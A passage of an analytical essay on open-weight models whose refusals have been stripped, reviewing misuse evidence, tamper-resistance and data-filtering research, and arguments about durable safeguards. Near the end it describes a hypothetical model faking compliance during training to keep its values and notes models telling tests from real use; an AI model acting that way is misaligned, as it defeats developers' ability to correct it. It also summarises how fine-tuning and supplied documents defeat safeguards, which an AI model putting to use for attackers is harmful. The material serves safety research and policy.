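The clearest evidence of harm involves image generators. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In the 2026 edition of their report, they also describe people using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. These harms are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The evidence also generally doesn't distinguish models stripped of their safeguards from jailbroken models or ordinary models that never refused.

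For language models, researchers have found more evidence of tools that could cause harm than of people harmed by them. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 GitHub programs, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 1,232 could be used for good or harm. A cybersecurity tool, for example, may help someone break into a network or help its owner find the weak points first. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that ran on uncensored models, some of them offering erotic role-play or malicious code. They also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. The listings show that sellers expected customers, but not what any customers went on to do.

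People share many modified open-weight models openly. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of models stripped of their safeguards, and one member, Andy Ogles, said the software was available on "kind of the black market". The public radio station WYSU (2026) pointed out that people can download it from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. According to Lin and colleagues, uploading such models breaks Hugging Face's content policy, but the site acts only when users report them, and a prohibited use can become established under that kind of enforcement.

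### What a stripped model still refuses

To find out how uncensored these models are, Sokhansanj put 50 requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied, wholly or partly, with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. A September 2025 preprint of the paper gave 74.1% and 18.8%, and the older result still circulates. The 20 modified models may not represent all 8,608, because Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models from each family. GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300 it almost always agreed with Sokhansanj's own grading.

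The "unsafe" requests in this test included some for phishing scripts or drug recipes, but also one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which counted because of Chinese content rules. Writing that poem breaks a norm in Beijing but may not be wrong in Taipei. The compliance rate therefore measures how far models depart from several sets of rules at once, and a higher rate doesn't always mean a model has worse values.

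Of the remaining 20%, about three percentage points were errors and nonsense, which Sokhansanj counted as failures to comply. In the other 17% or so, the stripped models declined or avoided the request. These figures are averages across models that differed widely, and the most compliant one did almost everything it was asked.

Removing refusals had the least effect on requests for biased material, such as a claim that women are unsuited to lead technology companies, but compliance with harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Sokhansanj suggests that the modifiers cared less about making models produce bigotry. If so, the remaining refusals partly reflect the modifiers' priorities.

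Some of what survives may never have come from safety training. Even the base version of Llama 2 gave no harmful answer to almost a third of the instructions in Qi and colleagues' tests. Pretraining text includes many examples of people objecting to cruel requests or changing the subject.

To tell whether a refusal comes from pretraining or from the developer's later training, researchers could give the same requests to a base model, the assistant its developer made from it, and an uncensored copy of that assistant. A refusal that appears in all three probably comes from pretraining. If the assistant and the uncensored copy refuse but the base model doesn't, some of the developer's training has survived the uncensoring.

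A model stripped of its refusals also keeps a value that its developers deliberately trained into it, which is helpfulness to whoever is using it. Its customers rarely notice this value because it is the one they want. Removing the refusals leaves fewer limits on that helpfulness, so an uncensored assistant explains a phishing script as patiently as a tax form.

### Finding the dominant use

Counting files doesn't show which use of open-weight models is dominant, because one file may have a million users and another none. Download counts are only a little better, because Hugging Face doesn't publish figures for individual users. Someone who runs a model on a newly rented computer each day may download it each time, and a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

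A better measure would be how much people use each version, in conversations or hours, and what they use it for. Services that run models for customers could publish part of this data. Sokhansanj found that only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, was uncensored, but that count doesn't measure how often people chose it. Developers can't monitor models on private computers, so researchers would need representative surveys or volunteers willing to share anonymous records from the software that runs their models. People who use a model for crime are unlikely to volunteer, so some of the data on criminal use would have to come from police and victim reports.

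Researchers could start with a simpler study that classifies a random sample of everything people have made from one popular open-weight model: medical and legal versions, translations, uncensored copies, political revisions and plain duplicates. This would give the first fair comparison of how often people remove a model's values and how often they adapt it for ordinary work, at least among published files. Researchers should also report the results separately for different groups of users, since the most common use among hospitals could be rare among people who write erotic fiction.

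## Whether values can, and should, be made hard to remove

If residents keep unscrewing the armrests from a city's benches, the city can weld them on. Some developers of open-weight models similarly hope to build in safeguards that remain when somebody changes the model's weights, which researchers call tamper resistance. Since enough retraining can undo any safeguard, the realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of retraining.

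Developers can train a model so that its refusals persist through further training, or they can leave dangerous material out of pretraining so that the model can provide less dangerous information if its refusals are removed.

### Training against an imagined attacker

Ordinary safety training makes a model safe at the weights *w* that the developer publishes. Tamper-resistant training also tries to make it safe at the weights an attacker would reach from there. In one common method, the developer plays the attacker on a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy becomes, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer then repeats this many times. If *A*(*w*) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, the developer is looking for the *w* that minimizes

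loss of usefulness(*w*) + *λ* × harm(*A*(*w*)),

where *λ* sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for durability. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the activations that harmful text produces inside the model, so that they no longer lead to a harmful answer.

A developer can simulate only some attacks, and a real attacker can use a different one. Papers that propose defences often report that these defences withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers have defeated even the best of them within several hundred training steps.

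In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, from training on harmless data to deliberate retraining for harm. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched for the settings that did the most damage without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than a tenth. Every model reached a harmfulness score of at least 0.74 under some attack. Most had eight billion weights or fewer, but in smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93.

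The limit on lost knowledge matters because, without it, the most damaging training cut one eight-billion-weight model's knowledge score from 59% to 18%. A model in that state agrees to almost anything but is much less useful to a criminal.

Five of the 21 models already had special defences. The most effective defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with that defence scored 0.18 on the knowledge test even before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks.

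Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned one defence against it, the attack brought a Qwen model to 0.07 instead of 0.56. This weaker attack is closer to what might happen if a hospital trained a model on records with a few bad examples than to what a determined stranger would do, and a defence that only withstands such carelessness would still be worth having.

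### Leaving knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological weapons in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got all of the text and others got a version without material related to such weapons.

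A simple program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a technical list. In the strict version of the filter, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, used for the last part of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

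The researchers tested the models on questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard set of questions, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

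The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge at all, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. A hospital that adapted a filtered model would therefore be unlikely to weaken this safeguard by accident.

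Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier defences had withstood, but running them took only about 17 hours on two chips, and 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' pretraining data. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, point out that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Finding suitable text might be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but they consider that an open question.

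The filter can also be bypassed without further training. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

When the study came out, Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Kyle O'Brien, the study's joint first author, now worries that the paper was too optimistic and that companies treat filtering as a complete solution (O'Brien, 2026, in a forum post). In 2025, it seemed that a model that had to look things up would add little, because an attacker could do the same searches without it. A year later, O'Brien had a team of AI agents running experiments around the clock and no longer found that argument convincing.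 An agent that can find, read and apply a manual is useful even to someone who could have found the manual alone.

Casper and colleagues also conclude that filtering training data can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a readiness to refuse. This is probably because a model needs a lot of text to learn a field, but can change its manner using abilities it already has. For example, any model trained on enough fiction can write a threat. Withholding knowledge is therefore the longest-lasting safeguard, while a readiness to refuse, the safeguard most like a value, is still easy to remove.

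### Testing the worst case before release

Somebody will probably strip the refusals from any popular open model, so a developer can do it first and test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the larger gpt-oss model but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They first trained away nearly all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests without hurting its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

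The released model scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer, but after the retraining it beat the human experts on them. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on nearly all of OpenAI's own biology tests. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the retrained model and o3 did about equally well. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model was below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both fields.

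Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with rival open models without giving the rivals the same training. This was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, and they probably overstated how much it added to what attackers could already get. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

Filtering did poorly in the same work. OpenAI had cut several collections of biology text by about half before training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers tried to remove all the text on their target subject, because a model may learn nearly as much from half the text on a subject as from all of it.

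Few developers report tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues read the documents for the most popular model, as of October 2025, from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released language models that year. Six organisations mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly. Only OpenAI reported tests of tampering, for gpt-oss, and none of the ten mentioned training to resist it. Some developers may have done such work without publishing it, but a hospital choosing between these models could not have used the documents to compare how well they resist tampering.

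### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot used filtering on one of the world's strongest open-weight models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

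Filtering's effect looks small or large depending on the comparison. It removed about a sixth of the new model's gain over its predecessor (9.5 of 57.5 points), but it doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack required ten steps to succeed in a row, each about as likely to succeed as a task in the test, the unfiltered model would complete it 37% of the time (0.905¹⁰) and the filtered one 12% (0.81¹⁰). Filtering would hinder an attacker much less if they could retry each failed step.

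O'Brien calls the results weak and fears that readers will remember only that Moonshot curbed the model's hacking. Someone replying to the post suspected that Moonshot would end up publishing the weights of a less important model. That now looks wrong, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in Raschka's December comparison.

Knowledge of hacking is probably harder to filter out than knowledge of biology. A company can sell a good programming assistant that knows little about biological viruses, but finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A capable model may also work out from general programming knowledge some of what the filter removed. The published scores don't show how much fine-tuning would recover the missing 9.5 points, which someone deciding whether to rely on the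 filter would most want to know.

### Whether ignorance can be a value

Although ignorance doesn't make a person honest, an artifact can embody a value without being honest. Children's scissors, for example, have blunt tips so that children won't stab themselves. It seems natural to say that the scissors embody safety, even though the designer only left out the sharp points.

By Kroes and van de Poel's definition, a filtered model can also embody safety. Moonshot removed the material to limit misuse, and the removal made Kimi worse at hacking. But Kimi still passes 81% of a hacking test, so the removal may not protect enough people to count as promoting safety, just as slightly rounding the tips of scissors doesn't make them safe for a toddler.

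Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data would build in safety but not caution, because caution is a response to danger and a lack of knowledge isn't. If someone gives the assistant a manual for breaking into a bank's computers, a cautious model declines to use it. A model that just hadn't seen the manual before reads it and uses it, as the filtered biology models did with the passages they were given.

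Klenk's account starts from what people can do with the model. A beginner who switches from the previous Kimi to the new one gets far more help with hacking, with or without the filter, and there is reason to oppose that. A network's owner also gets more help defending it, though the filter presumably removes some of that help too. On this account, the model has both considerable negative value and considerable positive value, and the filter slightly reduces each.

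The accounts disagree here because they make different comparisons. The design account compares Kimi with the model Moonshot would have built without the filter, which is a fair way to judge Moonshot's work. The affordance account compares what people can do now with what they could do before the release, which is more useful to a bank worried about burglars.

### Reasons to keep models alterable

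Suppose engineers found a way to make any refusal permanent. DeepSeek could have used it to protect R1's refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square, and Perplexity could not have removed them to make R1 1776. The technique would work equally well whether a refusal protects people or a government, so anyone who wants it has to consider who else would use it.

Developers also make honest mistakes. The people who rated the company's assistant might, for example, have taught it to treat every question about contraception as dangerous. If the refusals were easy to change, a clinic that had downloaded the model could correct this in an afternoon. Otherwise, it would have to wait for the company to notice, agree and publish a new version. Van de Poel stressed that values also change after engineers finish a design. A permanent refusal would preserve the opinions held when the model was trained.

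*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a policy framework by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, makes a broader case for openness. It says that some safety research needs direct access to a model's weights, and that people can adapt open models to languages and professions that large companies neglect. Only part of this requires removable safeguards. Researchers can read the weights of a tamper-resistant model as easily as any other, but they couldn't easily suppress its refusals to see what else changes, and such experiments are among the most informative.

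Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open models matter most where nobody can train their own. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offered the chips that AI needs. Other countries can download a finished model and adapt it, or send their data abroad. Gomes predicts that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers that are harder to supervise, which would move the risk rather than reduce it.

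This is an argument against restricting access, not against durable safeguards themselves. If such safeguards worked, governments would have less reason to restrict open models, and the countries Gomes discusses would be better off. Those countries would lose out only if a defence also made a model harder to adapt, or less capable to begin with, as the best defence in TamperBench did.

### Reasons to make safeguards last

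In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month. Since nobody can recall published weights, an open-weight model's safeguards need to work from the day of release.

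Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should show a model is safe enough for each degree of openness before moving to it. Z.AI followed a similar plan with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Vetted security firms tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company scheduled the release of the weights for last. Staged release gives developers and defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make a model's refusals harder to remove once the weights are public.

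Durable safeguards would also help users who never wanted to remove them, such as the hospital, which could otherwise lose the assistant's refusals by accident.

Tse and colleagues observe that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards for everybody. If removal costs $1,000 and 10,000 people download the result, that is ten cents each. Even if removal cost $1 million, it would be $100 each. The hospital can't spread its retraining costs this way because it keeps its model to itself. A defence that made every kind of retraining harder could therefore burden the hospital more than the stranger's customers.

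But somebody first has to pay the full cost of removing a model's values, usually to give the result away. Most of the accounts that 10a Labs found publishing uncensored models had published only one. Hobbyists will spend an evening and perhaps a few hundred dollars on this, but they are unlikely to spend a million. If removal were expensive, mainly companies and governments would still do it, and they are fewer and easier to identify.

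The case for making values hard to remove is strongest where a single misuse could do enormous harm and few people have a lawful use for the help the model refuses, as with biological weapons. It is weak for political topics, rude language and most medical questions, where users often have good reason to disagree with the developer. Current techniques suit this division fairly well, because filtering training data works on whole scientific fields but does little to make a model's manners or opinions permanent. For hacking, it is hard both to decide whether a model's limits should be durable and to make them so with these techniques.

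### Who may correct a model

Firmly held values may also conflict with accepting correction. Developers often discover mistakes in a model's values only after people start using it, so they want the model to let them retrain it or switch it off. A model that stayed cautious no matter what anyone did would stay just as cautious if its caution were misguided.

Current defences make the weights harder to change, but the conflict is mild because a developer can keep an undefended copy, correct it and publish it as a new version. The clinic can't do this because it has only the defended file.

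The conflict would be much sharper if a model acted to protect its own values, for example by giving its trainers the answers they wanted and returning to its old conduct afterwards. Both outsiders and the company that made the model might then fail to train the caution out of it. To act this way, the model would have to recognise when it was in training. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, a related skill.

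Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals with this by generally ranking safety, which there means not undermining appropriate human oversight, above the model's other values. That can work for a closed model because the company decides who trains it. But anyone who has the file of an open-weight model can train it, and the clinic's correction may look much like the stranger's sabotage, since both consist of examples in which the model answers something it used to refuse. Safeguards that any trainer can remove aren't durable, but making a model resist all retraining would also preserve its mistakes.

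Van de Poel's unchangeable norms wouldn't stop people who hold a model's file from altering it, but some engineers hope that hardware could establish who is allowed to do so. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypted models that nobody can modify or run until an authorised party unlocks them. Gomes favours chips that keep a verifiable record of large training runs. Either approach might let a hospital identify itself and adapt a model while preventing anonymous strangers from doing the same. The encryption methods haven't yet worked on models as large as the leading ones, and Gomes concedes that older chips and civil liberties pose problems for hardware checks. Whoever held the keys would also have much of the control that open release is supposed to spread, so DeepSeek could have refused to let Perplexity modify R1 if it had held them.

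### What removal would have to cost

Advocates on both sides base their arguments on how difficult it is to remove a safeguard, but nobody has measured this well. Researchers report the difficulty in training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and Casper and colleagues found no agreed way to compare these. Steps are a particularly poor unit because ten thousand of them can require few resources.

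Money would be a better measure of how hard values are to remove. Let *R* be the least that a competent team must spend to get harmful help of a set standard from a model while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. *R* should include the cost of data and skilled work as well as computing. The testers should be independent of the developer and free to use any method, including giving the model documents to read. They should measure whether the model's answers would help an attacker, since a model that is willing to answer may still give useless answers.

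Two further figures would show what *R* is worth. Let *S* be the cheapest way to get the same help elsewhere, perhaps from another model or a hired expert. An attacker pays whichever is lower, so the protection a safeguard gives is

min(*R*, *S*).

Raising *R* from $10,000 to $1 million protects nobody if a rival model of equal ability can be stripped of its safeguards for $200. One careful developer can therefore achieve little alone. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company may freely publish what another considers too dangerous. The last figure, *A*, is the amount the safeguard adds to the cost of ordinary adaptation, such as making the hospital's note-taker or teaching the model Hungarian. It includes any ability the model loses.

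If *R* stays at tens of dollars whatever developers try, they can't make safeguards durable and can only choose whether to publish a model at all. If they can raise *R* to millions for knowledge about weapons while *A* stays near zero, people who want alterable models would give up very little by accepting that safeguard. The choice is harder if *A* rises along with *R*, because more protection from the stranger then means a worse model for the hospital, and somebody has to decide how to balance the two. We could use these figures to assess the benefits and drawbacks of durability, but not to decide whether a particular refusal should last, which was the issue in the dispute over R1's answers about Taiwan.

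Testers would have to repeat the measurements often, because *R* falls as computing gets cheaper and each new open model may lower *S*. A model can also become more dangerous when people connect it to better tools, even if its weights stay the same, which is roughly what changed O'Brien's mind within a year.
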